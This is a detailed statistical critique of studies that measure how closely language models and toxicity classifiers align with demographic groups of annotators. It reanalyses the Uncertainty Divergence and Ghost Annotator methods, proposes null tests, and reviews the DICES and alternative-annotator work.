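The main evidence of bias comes from a measure that Urbinati and colleagues call Uncertainty Divergence. They sort the deltas into negative, zero and positive, and calculate the share in each category for all annotators together and for each group. They then compare the two distributions using KL divergence. The reported values, in thousandths, cover these ranges:

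| Group | SBIC, 11 models | CREHate, 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.04–1.0 | 0.8–2.3 |
| White women | 0.1–2.0 | 0.55–1.2 |
| Non-white men | 3.4–10 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Non-white women | 0.45–6.6 | 1.5–1.8 |

The CREHate column leaves out Twitter-RoBERTa-Base because the model's average delta and four divergences on CREHate are identical to those of Refugees on SBIC. Two models on two corpora are very unlikely to match on all five numbers, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The CREHate set is more suspect because its value for non-white men is 10, at least 25 times as high as any other model's.

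On SBIC, every model had its highest divergence for one of the two non-white groups. Urbinati and colleagues interpret this as a sign of bias and suggest that the bias comes from training data that poorly represents non-white people. But a small group will tend to differ more from the pool just because it makes up less of the pool.

Sap and colleagues report that 82 percent of SBIC's annotators were White. Suppose that White annotators supply 82 percent of the labels and dissent on 5 percent of them, while everyone else dissents on 7 percent. Counting only whether each delta is zero or non-zero, the divergence is 0.13 thousandths for White annotators and 2.2 thousandths for the rest. Swapping the two dissent rates gives 0.10 and 2.6 thousandths. In both cases the smaller group looks much further from the pool, even though the calculation doesn't involve a model.

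CREHate is a useful comparison because it is more balanced than SBIC. Each country supplied the same number of labels, and judging by the racial makeup of the annotators, White people gave roughly half of them. The pattern from SBIC largely disappears. Non-White men had the lowest divergence of any group for all ten models in the table, and White men had the highest for three of them. We would expect this if the SBIC result came mainly from the makeup of its annotator pool.

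The meaning of "non-white" also changes between the corpora. In SBIC, it refers to minorities in the United States and Canada. In CREHate, about three-quarters of non-white annotators' labels come from Singapore and South Africa, so racial differences are mixed with differences between countries. Lee and colleagues found that labels from Singapore and South Africa agreed less than those from any other pair of countries (74.0 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for Australia and the United Kingdom), so combining the two countries' annotators produces a group whose labels often differ.

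### Why the divergences barely depend on the model

On CREHate, ten different models gave nearly the same values for non-white men and for non-white women. The formula explains this. An annotator who agrees with the majority always has a delta of 0, and one who dissents almost never does. The divergence can therefore be split into two terms:

divergence = difference in how often people dissent + d × difference in the signs of dissenters' deltas

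Here d is the share of all labels that dissent from the majority, and both differences are KL divergences. How often people dissent depends only on the annotators, so it is the same for every model. The model affects only the signs of the deltas, which add little to the divergence for SBIC because d is 0.049. If half of all dissenters' deltas are positive but 60 percent of a group's are, the second term adds only 0.0010 to that group's divergence.

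A difference in dissent rates could by itself account for many of the SBIC values. A group that dissents on 6.9 percent of its labels, compared with 4.9 percent for the pool, would have a divergence of 3.4 thousandths, the same as HateBERT's value for non-white men. The groups' actual dissent rates may be different, but a value of this size doesn't require any difference in how well the model's probabilities fit the group.

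The divergence also doesn't show the direction in which a group differs from the pool. A group that dissents on only 3.3 percent of its labels would score 3.5 thousandths, nearly the same as the group that dissents on 6.9 percent. If the pool's dissenting deltas are half positive and half negative, a group with 70 percent positive deltas gets the same value as one with 70 percent negative deltas. The model usually favors the majority over the dissenters in one of these two groups and the dissenters in the other, and only the first pattern could reasonably count as bias against the group.

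The F1 scores show the same ambiguity. IMSyPP, Refugees and OLMo all had a divergence of 0.010 for non-white men on SBIC. On these men's labels, IMSyPP's F1 was 0.04 lower than its overall F1, while Refugees' was 0.029 higher and OLMo's was 0.051 higher. Urbinati and colleagues see cases like Refugees and OLMo as hidden bias, in which a model predicts a group's labels accurately but with low confidence. A simpler explanation is that the divergence doesn't measure confidence.

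### Does the average delta add anything to accuracy?

Urbinati and colleagues argue that uncertainty measures something F1 does not, because the two are uncorrelated. Their evidence is a t-test between the models' F1 scores and average deltas, with p-values of 0.14 for SBIC and 0.11 for CREHate. But a t-test normally compares two averages and doesn't test whether two measures are correlated. Comparing averages would also be strange here, since the F1 scores average about 0.43 and the deltas are close to 0. That difference would produce a tiny p-value, so the reported values must come from some other calculation.

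Calculating the correlation between F1 and average delta from the published figures for the 11 models gives 0.36 on SBIC and 0.50 on CREHate. The p-values are about 0.27 and 0.12, so only the one for CREHate is close to the paper's.

With 11 models, neither correlation is significant, but the measures could still be related. The 95 percent intervals run from about −0.30 to 0.79 for SBIC and from −0.14 to 0.85 for CREHate, so the true correlations could be anywhere from weakly negative to strongly positive. A positive correlation is plausible because a model that gives more probability to majority labels will usually match more annotators.

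### Clustering annotators by their deltas

A second part of the study groups annotators without using their demographics, as Deng and colleagues did with learned embeddings. Urbinati and colleagues divide the range from −1 to 1 into 40 equal bins and record what share of an annotator's deltas falls into each. This gives every annotator a vector of 40 numbers for each model. They tried between 10 and 100 bins and chose 40 because finer divisions added little to the clustering.

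They then use k-means to sort the annotators into four clusters, to match the number of demographic groups. If the clusters have different demographic makeups, they take this as a sign that the model is less fair. They measure the difference with a form of JS divergence that they call Demographic Divergence:

Demographic Divergence = Σ πᵢ × KL(Pᵢ ‖ M)

Here πᵢ is the share of annotators in cluster i, Pᵢ is the demographic makeup of that cluster, and M is the makeup of all clusters combined. The result is 0 if every cluster has the same makeup.

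The clusters probably separate people mainly by how often they dissent. All the zeros fall into one bin, from 0 to 0.05, which holds about 95 percent of a typical SBIC annotator's deltas. Suppose two people each dissent on 5 percent of their labels, and the model strongly favors the majority's label when the first dissents but the dissenter's label when the second does. Their vectors differ by 0.05 in two bins, a distance of 0.07. If two people instead dissent on 5 and 20 percent of their labels, and all their non-zero deltas are in the same bin, the distance is 0.21, three times as large, even though the model favors the same side for both.

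K-means also treats the bins as unrelated categories, so a delta of 0.61 is as far from 0.66, in the next bin, as from −0.61. Earth mover's distance would avoid this.

Many of the vectors rest on very little data. Urbinati and colleagues excluded people who had labeled fewer than 20 posts, but at a dissent rate of 4.9 percent, someone who labeled 20 posts has only about one non-zero delta. The cutoff may also have changed the makeup of CREHate. Its 405 British annotators, 89 percent of whom were White, gave about 20 labels each on average, so the cutoff probably removed many of them.

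Urbinati and colleagues report higher Demographic Divergence on SBIC than on CREHate. MuRIL had the highest value of any model, and Mistral did comparatively well. The researchers also observed that clusters with more women or non-white people tended to have higher uncertainty, and they recommend Mistral as the best compromise between accuracy and uncertainty. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because random clusters also differ in makeup. With four clusters and four groups, the average divergence under random assignment is about 9/(2N), where N is the number of annotators, or 0.0045 for 1,000 annotators and 0.0225 for 200. A null test would show which values are higher than expected by chance.

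The paper also seems to calculate or present the measure incorrectly. It describes OLMo's Demographic Divergence as negative, which the formula doesn't allow. The paper may have rescaled the values to rank the models, but then a negative number would mean only that OLMo was below average. It wouldn't support the paper's conclusion that OLMo's uncertainty was unevenly spread across groups.

### Scores without a calibration set

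Urbinati and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a source of rigorous uncertainty estimates that stay valid when the data change. The standard guarantee doesn't hold under such changes, though Angelopoulos and Bates present special versions for changes that are known or gradual. The guarantee also applies to prediction sets, and the study has none because it uses a score without a calibration set or threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the scores are not valid predictions on their own. The deltas are therefore differences between a model's probabilities with no coverage guarantee, and any claim about bias has to rest on the usual statistical tests.

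Lai and colleagues, the same four researchers plus one, describe a calibration set in their later work on the "Ghost Annotator". They say their scores reflect statistical misalignment rather than causal bias.

The deltas could still be useful if researchers looked only at dissenting labels. A group's average delta would then show whether the model gives more probability to the majority's label or the dissenters' label, and by how much. Suppose a model gives dissenting labels an average probability of 0.3 when the annotators are non-white and 0.4 when they are White. The average deltas are +0.4 and +0.2, so the model leans more strongly toward the majority's label when the dissenters are non-white. Unlike Uncertainty Divergence, this comparison has a direction and doesn't depend on how often each group dissents. It would still need a null test and a check that the groups dissented on similar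 posts.

Researchers could also use the whole conformal prediction procedure, as some already do for other purposes. For example, *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) combines it with predictions of annotator disagreement to help decide which comments people should review.

To study group alignment, researchers could draw one annotator's label at random for each text, calibrate the sets on some of the texts, and check how often the sets contain each group's labels on the rest. Using individual labels avoids the problem that Stutz and colleagues found with combined labels, and drawing one per text prevents several labels of the same text from counting as separate examples. If the sets contained 91 percent of White annotators' labels but only 80 percent of Black annotators', the model's probabilities would fit Black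 annotators' labels less well.

Small gaps in coverage would mean little, since coverage typically varies between 88 and 92 percent when the target is 90, even with 1,000 calibration examples. A larger gap could arise simply because Black annotators disagreed more with one another, a problem that also affects EMD similarity.

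## The Ghost Annotator and a check of its group ranking

Urbinati and colleagues used a conformity delta that is 0 for any annotator who chose the majority's label. In June 2026, Lai and colleagues improved the formula by replacing the majority's label with the model's, so a score of 0 now means that the annotator and the model chose the same label.

They use these scores to find which groups of annotators a model resembles. Their main finding is that four models were all furthest from Sub-Saharan African men aged 18 to 30 and nearest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups' figures are close to what chance would give and the four models' results are probably not independent. It is also unclear whether being near the "Ghost Annotator" means agreeing or disagreeing with the model.

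### Labels that no annotator chose

A ghost prediction is a label that the model chose and none of the text's annotators did. If six people rate a comment 1, 2 or 3 and the model rates it 5, the model has made a ghost prediction. Lai and colleagues report how often this happens:

ghost prediction rate = texts where no annotator chose the model's label / all texts

They tested four instruction-tuned models from 2024: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models rated texts from four corpora, two of which Alipour and colleagues also used:

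| Corpus | Texts | What people rated | Raters per text | Share of the scale used | Ghost rate for random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 627 | hate speech, 1–5 | 5.5 | 58% | 42% |
| CADE | 2,094 | unacceptability, 1–4 | 5.7 | 50% | 50% |
| Disentangling | 4,554 | offensiveness, 0–4 | 32.3 | 92% | 8% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,461 | violence, 0–4 | 5.9 | 35% | 65% |

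The "share of the scale used" is the average share of the possible labels that at least one annotator chose. The last column follows from it, because a model that picked labels at random would make a ghost prediction whenever it picked a label that no annotator chose.

All four models had their lowest ghost prediction rate on Disentangling, as almost any model would, because 32 people leave few labels unused. Comparing models on the same texts is more informative. Smaller models generally made more ghost predictions than larger ones, with Annotators with Attitudes as the main exception.

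A ghost prediction may still be a judgment that some people would make. If 10 percent of people would give a comment a certain label, there is a 59 percent chance that none of five raters will choose it, but only a 3 percent chance with 32 raters. In the three smaller rating pools, many ghost predictions could therefore be minority opinions that went unrecorded by chance.

### How confident the models were

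Lai and colleagues report that the smaller models were more confident across all predictions, while the larger ones were more confident in their ghost predictions. They suggest that larger pretraining corpora encode the norms of the majority culture more strongly, which makes larger models most confident where those norms conflict with minority views. They didn't test this explanation, and it fits ghost predictions poorly, because a model that had absorbed the majority's norms should choose the majority's label, but a ghost prediction matches neither the majority's label nor the minority's.

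The confidence results are also hard to interpret because the paper describes more than one score. The formula in its appendix multiplies 2/K, where K is the number of labels, by the gap between the model's probabilities for its own label and for the annotator's label. Suppose a model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.24 and each of four others 0.19. Its score is 0 when an annotator agrees and 0.02 when one disagrees. For a model that gives its chosen label 0.80 and each of the others 0.05, the scores are 0 and 0.30. If both models match the same number of annotators, the less certain model has the lower average score.

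Lai and colleagues interpret lower scores as less uncertainty. If their comparison uses this formula, the smaller models may have looked confident only because their probabilities were nearly even. The finding about ghost predictions could also be reversed, since a low score there means the model gave the annotators' labels almost as much probability as its own. Both findings make sense if the comparison instead uses the Brier score of the label the model chose, which falls as confidence rises. Reporting the average probability of the chosen label would remove the ambiguity.

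Lai and colleagues also conclude that models become less certain as annotators disagree more. They compared the scores of ghost predictions with the share of annotators outside the majority and found the strongest correlation on Disentangling, a similar pattern on CADE, and weaker relationships on the other two corpora. The correlation on Disentangling was negative. Under the appendix formula, this means the model favored its own label less strongly when annotators disagreed more, which supports the conclusion. Under the Brier score of the chosen label, which is the formula that makes sense of the earlier results, it would mean the opposite.

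This comparison also leaves out the comments that divided people most, because a model can make a ghost prediction only if the annotators left some label unused. On Disentangling, they used an average of 4.58 of the five labels per comment, so at most 42 percent of the comments had an unused label.

### Three numbers for each annotator

To compare people with a model, Lai and colleagues calculate a score for each of an annotator's ratings and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The annotator's vector consists of the three quartiles, which are the values a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the list.

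The idea comes from collaborative filtering, a technique that recommends products by finding users with similar tastes. Its original version compares two users' opinions of the same items. The quartile vectors don't record which texts an annotator rated, so Lai and colleagues can compare people who rated different texts, or even texts from different corpora. But this also discards the item-by-item comparison that collaborative filtering relies on. Two annotators can have identical vectors even if they disagreed with the model about different kinds of comment, one because the model was too strict and the other because it was too lenient.

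The vectors are also noisy. Each participant in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) rated 40 comments, and Davani and colleagues released these ratings as D3CODE. Someone who would match a model half the time in the long run could easily match it on 16 of the 40 or on 24. The middle quartile would be above 0 with 16 matches and exactly 0 with 24.

Lai and colleagues also build a vector for the model in the same way, but only from its ghost predictions, and call it the Ghost Annotator. They calculate its cosine similarity to each person's vector. This similarity depends on the proportions among the three numbers, not their size. They then take the quarter of annotators with the highest similarity and calculate the share of each demographic group that falls in it. If demographics made no difference, every group's share would be about 25 percent.

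The prompt asks for a single digit inside a short JSON template, but Lai and colleagues compute the scores from the digits' probabilities averaged over several steps of the model's answer. Most of those steps produce punctuation or the word "answer", so the digits' probabilities there have little to do with the rating. Using only the probabilities from the step that produces the digit would be safer.

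### What closeness to the Ghost Annotator means

Lai and colleagues say that the Ghost Annotator identifies the groups a model is most similar to. Elsewhere, they say it can identify the moderators a model *least* resembles, so that a platform could send them uncertain cases. These uses require opposite readings of the same similarity score, and the formula fits the second better.

By definition, no annotator agrees with a ghost prediction. If the model's label is always the one it finds most probable, every score that goes into the Ghost Annotator is therefore above 0, apart from exact ties. An annotator's own vector contains zeros if that person often agrees with the model. Here is how three hypothetical annotators would compare with a Ghost Annotator of (0.10, 0.20, 0.30):

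| Share of texts on which the annotator agrees with the model | Annotator's vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | (0, 0, 0.20) | 0.80 |
| 30% | (0, 0.15, 0.25) | 0.96 |
| 10% | (0.08, 0.18, 0.30) | 1.00 |

The annotator who agrees with the model least is the closest to its ghost. People who often disagree with the model will tend to land in the nearest quarter, though not always, because similarity also depends on how unequal the three numbers are. Plain Brier scores give the same pattern, since they are also much lower when the annotator agrees. The method fails for anyone who agrees with the model on more than three-quarters of the texts, because that person's vector is (0, 0, 0) and its cosine similarity is undefined.

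The paper also says that it normalizes the scores within each corpus, but it gives no formula. Dividing every score by the same constant would not change which annotators are nearest, but subtracting an average could. Without such a shift, a group with a low share in the nearest quarter is more likely to agree with the model than to be misrepresented by it, which would reverse the paper's main finding.

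### The ranking of groups

Lai and colleagues ranked groups only in Disentangling, the one corpus with a balanced mix of annotators. They combined age, gender and region and kept the ten largest groups. These contain 1,487 of the 4,309 participants, and the ranking leaves out the other 38 possible groups. Nobody in the ten groups is over 50 or from the Sinosphere.

They first compared these annotators with Ghost Annotators built from the models' ratings of the same corpus, then with Ghost Annotators built from ratings of the other three corpora. The second comparison gave 12 rankings, one for each combination of four models and three corpora. In all 12, the young Sub-Saharan African men had the lowest share in the nearest quarter and the women from Oceania the highest.

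The men's share was between 21.3 and 21.8 percent every time, and the women's was between 28.4 and 29.1 percent. Because models from Meta and Alibaba gave such similar results, Lai and colleagues suggest that the results have a shared cause that precedes fine-tuning. They think the models' pretraining corpora probably underrepresent Sub-Saharan African views of what is offensive.

They also point out that these men were the largest of the ten groups, and conclude that recruiting more annotators from a group isn't enough to align models with it. But the measure is a share of each group, so a large group has no advantage. The study also didn't train any of the models on these annotators' ratings, so it can't show what recruiting more of them would do.

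### How far the shares are from chance

If the nearest quarter were a random selection of annotators, a group's share would vary around 25 percent with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

where n is the number of people in the group. Averaging the 12 cross-corpus figures for each of the two groups gives:

| | Sub-Saharan African men, 18–30 | Women from Oceania, 30–50 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 169 | 133 |
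| Average share in the nearest quarter | 21.6% | 28.8% |
| Standard error, counting each person once | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Distance from 25% | 1.0 standard errors | 1.0 standard errors |

Both shares are about one standard error from 25 percent. With ten groups, chance alone would usually produce more extreme shares than these, with the lowest averaging about 19.5 percent and the highest about 30.5 percent.

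Counting each person four times, once for each model, would assume that the models give independent information about a person, although they all score the same 40 ratings. It would also halve the standard errors and put both groups about two standard errors from 25 percent. Even then, chance alone would put at least one of ten groups that far from 25 percent more than a third of the time, and two or more about 7 percent of the time.

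The other eight groups are all less than one standard error from 25 percent, even when each person counts once. A simple test of all ten together squares each group's distance in standard errors and adds the results. Chance should give a total of about 10. The cross-corpus figures give 11.2 if each person counts four times and 2.8 if each counts once. Neither total suggests that the groups differ by more than chance.

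### Were the annotators pooled?

A total as low as 2.8 would be unusual, and so would 12 nearly identical rankings. The fractions in the results suggest an explanation for both.

For several combinations of model and corpus, Lai and colleagues report that 0.2145 of the 169 men were in the nearest quarter, which would be 36.25 men. The fraction 145/676 rounds to 0.2145, and 676 is four times the number of men. The women's shares are multiples of 1/532, and 532 is four times the number of women. All 120 cross-corpus figures, for ten groups in 12 rankings, fit this pattern. An arbitrary figure for the men, rounded to four decimal places, would fit it about 7 percent of the time. When the Ghost Annotator comes from Disentangling itself, the shares correspond to whole numbers of people, such as 46 of the 169 men.

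The most likely explanation is that each annotator had four vectors, one per model, and that Lai and colleagues pooled all the vectors for the cross-corpus comparisons. This is an inference from the arithmetic, because the paper's appendices don't mention pooling. Averaging four separate rankings would produce the same fractions. The experiment's code should show which method they used.

Under either explanation, each cross-corpus ranking combines annotator vectors from all four models, and only the Ghost Annotator differs between rankings. Every Ghost Annotator consists of three positive numbers in increasing order, so Ghost Annotators from different models and corpora may well point in similar directions and pick out nearly the same people. The agreement between Meta's and Alibaba's models would then result largely from how the comparison is constructed, and would not count as four confirmations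 or as evidence about pretraining corpora.

The 12 rankings also don't test the finding on new annotators, because the people and their ratings always come from Disentangling, whichever corpus supplies the Ghost Annotator.

### Results for each model separately

The comparisons within Disentangling appear to use only each model's own annotator vectors, so they show better how far the models agree. These are the shares in the nearest quarter:

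| Model | Sub-Saharan African men, 18–30 | Women from Oceania, 30–50 | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.2% | 35.3% | Latin American men, 18–30 (20.4%) | Women from Oceania, 30–50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 33.1% | Sub-Saharan African men, 18–30 | Men from the Indian cultural sphere, 30–50 (34.1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24.3% | 28.6% | Women from the Indian cultural sphere, 18–30 (22.0%) | Arab men, 18–30 (29.2%) |
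| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.8% | 29.3% | Sub-Saharan African men, 18–30 | Women from the Indian cultural sphere, 18–30 (31.8%) |

The ranking changes from model to model, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. Young Sub-Saharan African men have the lowest share for two models but the second highest for Llama 3.1 8B. Young women from the Indian cultural sphere have the lowest share for one Qwen model and the highest for the other.

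One figure is hard to attribute to chance. For Llama 3.2 1B, only 22 of the 169 men were in the nearest quarter, when about 42 would be expected. That is 3.6 standard errors below 25 percent, and chance would produce a gap this large somewhere among the 40 figures only about 1 percent of the time. Something about these men's ratings does seem to set them apart for this model, but if closeness to the ghost reflects disagreement, it may be that they agreed with the model unusually often.

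The women from Oceania have a share above 25 percent for all four models. Their average is 31.6 percent, which is 1.8 standard errors above 25 percent if each woman counts as one observation and 3.5 if she counts as four. The correct figure lies between the two, so this pattern deserves a proper test, although the group stands out partly because it is the highest of ten. The men from Oceania have the lowest average of the ten groups, 20.6 percent. The same two groups rank highest and lowest in the cross-corpus rankings, as one would expect if those rankings combined the four models' vectors.

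### From two groups to a region

Lai and colleagues' evidence concerns young Sub-Saharan African men, but they describe models as diverging from Sub-Saharan African annotators in general. Young women from the region had an average cross-corpus share of 23.7 percent, about a third of a standard error below 25 percent. The two groups at the extremes of the ranking differ in age, gender and region, so comparing them can't show which attribute matters.

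Davani and colleagues report that all the Sub-Saharan African participants lived in Ghana or Nigeria, and all those from Oceania lived in Australia or New Zealand. Every participant had to report a high level of English. The results may not hold for people in other countries or for those who mostly use other languages.

Region is also only a rough predictor of how people judge offensiveness. Davani and colleagues surveyed their participants about moral concerns, such as care and purity, and found that individual moral values affected ratings far more than region did. They also found that a popular toxicity model aligned more closely with people from particular regions and with particular moral values. Models therefore plausibly match some regions better than others, though the Ghost Annotator rankings are poor evidence for this. Grouping the same annotators by moral values might reveal larger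 differences.

### The shuffling test

Lai and colleagues compared their results with chance in two ways, repeating each 100 times. In the first, they replaced the annotators' similarities with random numbers between the lowest and highest real values. In the second, they shuffled the real similarities. They then used a Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in another. The real data differed significantly from both random versions, so they concluded that the annotators' similarities are not due to chance.

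The comparison with random numbers doesn't show whether demographic groups differ. If the real similarities cluster near 1 while the random numbers are spread evenly over the range, the test will find a difference between the two sets even if every demographic group is the same.

Shuffling the real similarities comes closer to testing the ranking, but what it shows depends on which numbers Lai and colleagues compared. Shuffling changes which person has each similarity but leaves the overall list the same, so comparing the two complete lists would find no difference. The significant result must therefore come from a narrower comparison, perhaps of the similarities within particular groups. That could show that some group differs from the rest. But they don't report results for each group, so the test can't support the claim that these men are the furthest from the models or these women the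 nearest.

A more suitable null test would repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among annotators, keeping each person's four vectors together, and record the lowest and highest of the ten groups' shares after each shuffle. Davani and colleagues have published the participants' age, gender and region, so other researchers could run this test.

They could also calculate how often each group's ratings match each model's, which would show what the similarities mean. If the young Sub-Saharan African men match Llama 3.2 1B more often than other groups do, their 13 percent share indicates agreement with the model. If they match it less often, Lai and colleagues' interpretation would be right for that model, but the very different result for Llama 3.1 8B would still need an explanation.

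## Testing whether a measure finds the right group

Any measure of group alignment will rank some group first, even if the model is equally close to all of them. The Ghost Annotator study put the same two groups at the ends of twelve rankings, probably because every ranking reused the same people's ratings. To find out whether a measure detects alignment, researchers can test it on cases where they know the right answer. Four such tests need only the ratings a study already has.

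### Four tests with known answers

Shuffling the group labels should remove the ranking. In this null test, described earlier, each person's ratings stay together and each group keeps its size. Researchers should count how many shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one and also report each group's average score across the shuffles. If a small group still tends to come last when its members are random people, the measure penalizes small groups, and the averages show by how much.

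A measure should rank the groups the same way on two halves of the texts. Researchers split the texts at random, rank the groups on each half, correlate the two rankings, and repeat with many different splits. If the same people rated both halves, a few unusual annotators can produce the same ranking twice, so it is better to split the annotators too. Splitting the texts by topic, as suggested earlier for surveys, makes the test harder to pass and more informative.

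A measure should score a model built to copy one group as closest to that group. To test this, researchers take a random half of the group's annotators and use their label distributions as an artificial model's probabilities. They then score this model against the other half of the group and against every other group. Repeating this for each group shows how often the measure identifies the right one. The artificial model's probabilities should be about as concentrated as those of real models, since many measures treat concentrated and spread-out probabilities differently. Researchers can also mix the group's distribution with everyone's, for example 20 percent to 80 percent, to find the weakest alignment the measure can detect.

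Prompting a real model to imitate a group is a poor substitute because the imitation may fail. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a small Gemma model rated the safety of AI-generated images. Its rank correlation with demographic groups' ratings averaged 0.024 without demographic information in the prompt and 0.23 with it. As in the earlier prompting experiments, this improvement could come from better ratings in general.

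Finally, the result should depend on the model's answers. To test this, researchers can replace those answers with equal probabilities for every label, one constant answer, or the model's own answers shuffled among the texts. If the groups stay in the same order, that order comes from the human ratings. The survey rankings that followed the entropy of each group's answers would fail this test. Comparing two real models is less informative, because models with similar training may really be closest to the same group.

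### An illustration: copying a group that the measure misses

The numbers in this example are invented. Groups A and B judge whether texts are offensive, and on every text, 60 percent of group B would say yes. An artificial model copies group B exactly, so it always gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6. With two labels, EMD similarity is 1 minus the difference between this probability and the share of raters who said yes. These are the average scores:

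| Share of A who would say yes | Raters per text | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Closest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Everyone in both groups | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| 40% | 7 from A, 1 from B | 0.77 | 0.52 | A |
| 40% | 1 from each | 0.48 | 0.52 | B |
| 90% | 1 from each | 0.58 | 0.52 | A |

When the model is a perfect copy of group B and everyone rates the texts, the measure correctly picks B. With seven raters from group A and one from B, it wrongly picks A. Using one rater from each group fixes this, and if different people rate each text, 50 texts are enough to get the right answer about 97 percent of the time. But the fix fails when 90 percent of group A would say yes, because a nearly unanimous group is easier to match.

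A different score passes in all these cases, provided that each group has at least two raters per text:

corrected distance = (p − s)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

Here p is the model's probability of "offensive", s is the share of the group's raters who said yes, and n is the number of raters in the group. The subtraction removes the distance that random sampling adds on average. Over many texts, the result averages 0 for group B and either 0.04 or 0.09 for group A, regardless of the number of raters. The result can be negative for a single text, so only the average is meaningful.

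### What 112 annotators could show

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, applied the shuffling test to the safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations in DICES-350. They kept 112 annotators, in ten groups defined by race and gender. Five models rated each conversation from 1 to 5. GPT-4, prompted to analyze each conversation before rating it, gave the best results. Its ratings, reduced to safe or unsafe, correlated at 0.59 with the share of annotators who called a conversation unsafe. The median annotator's correlation with the average was 0.51.

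Movva and colleagues then calculated GPT-4's correlation with each group's average and compared it with the values from 5,000 shuffles. All ten correlations fell inside the range that contained 99 percent of the shuffled values. They concluded that the dataset is too small to settle whether GPT-4 aligns more with some groups than others, so the result does not show that it aligns equally with all of them.

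The width of these ranges indicates how large a difference the study could detect. For Latinx women, the range was 0.44 to 0.64, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.04 for random groups of that size. The group's true correlation would have to be about 0.13 from the middle of the range for its measured correlation to fall outside the range four times out of five. In the five-dataset study, GPT-4o mini's gaps between White and Black annotators started at 0.05, and this study could easily miss a gap that small. Detecting it would take roughly seven times as many annotators, or about 80 per group instead of 11.

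Movva and colleagues also found that people in the same group varied greatly in how closely they matched GPT-4. The standard deviation of individual correlations was 0.107 across all annotators and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups. They argue that it would be lower within groups if group membership predicted alignment. Their result rules out large group effects, but not modest ones. If the groups' true averages had a standard deviation of 0.03, the typical spread within groups would fall only from 0.107 to 0.103, a drop too small to detect with 11 people per group.

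Correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness, so the test also couldn't show whether GPT-4's average rating was closer to that of White men, who called conversations safe unusually often.

Some of GPT-4's disagreements with annotators followed a clear pattern that had no obvious connection to demographics. It rated as safe 27 conversations that most annotators called unsafe, and in 17 of these the user was asking for advice. In one, a user admitted to cheating on a spouse and the chatbot recommended open and honest communication. GPT-4 rated the conversation completely safe, while 77 percent of annotators called it unsafe. But GPT-4 was stricter than most annotators about stereotypes and about neutral replies to hateful remarks.

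### Multilevel models for small groups

A multilevel model can make better use of small groups than a separate calculation for each one. Like the reanalysis of Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings, it gives every annotator and every item a separate baseline. It also assumes that group effects come from a common distribution, which pulls uncertain estimates toward the overall average. In a simple case,

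adjusted difference = raw difference × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true group differences, σ is the standard deviation among individuals within a group, and n is the number of people in the group. With σ at 0.107, τ at 0.03 and 11 people, a raw difference of 0.05 shrinks to 0.023. With 80 people, it shrinks only to 0.043. A Bayesian version estimates τ from the data and reports the range of plausible values, although ten groups won't determine it precisely.

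In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) applied Bayesian multilevel models to DICES-350 and 990 related conversations, with 252 raters from the United States and India. They found that race and gender had strong combined effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, though only ten raters were Indigenous.

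In one conversation, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Seventy percent of the Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the White raters, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce roughly four gaps that large among 350 conversations, but the history of lynching makes it easy to believe that this one is not due to chance.

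Homan and colleagues studied differences between people and did not compare them with a language model. Their approach would suit that comparison well, using the distance between an annotator's rating and the model's as the outcome.

### Replacing an annotator with a model

Another line of work doesn't rank groups at all. It tests whether a model can take an annotator's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each annotator in turn:

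1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. Count how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost more.
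5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose there are 100 items and the margin is 0.1. The model does better than a crowdworker on 20 items, the crowdworker does better on 25, and they tie on 55. The crowdworker's rate is 0.05 higher, which is within the margin, but the test statistic is −0.75, which isn't low enough for the model to win. With the same proportions and nearly 500 items, the model would win, at least before the correction for multiple tests. A model can therefore fail just because there is too little data.

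Passing this test doesn't show that a model represents everyone. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under the test always predicts the majority's label, or the mean when labels are numbers and the score is based on squared error. If 80 percent of annotators belong to one group, a model that perfectly copied the other 20 percent would do badly wherever the groups disagreed. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified procedure for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

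The test also needs annotators who each labeled many of the same items, which rules out most crowdsourced datasets. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It replaces one of the three with the model's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, before and after the replacement. With three labels per item, the permitted loss is

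margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

A model passes if agreement does not fall by as much as the margin in at least 95 percent of the samples. On DICES-350, human agreement is 0.20 and the margin is 0.08, so agreement must reliably stay above 0.12. When the models reasoned before answering, average agreement after replacement was 0.22 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.06 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

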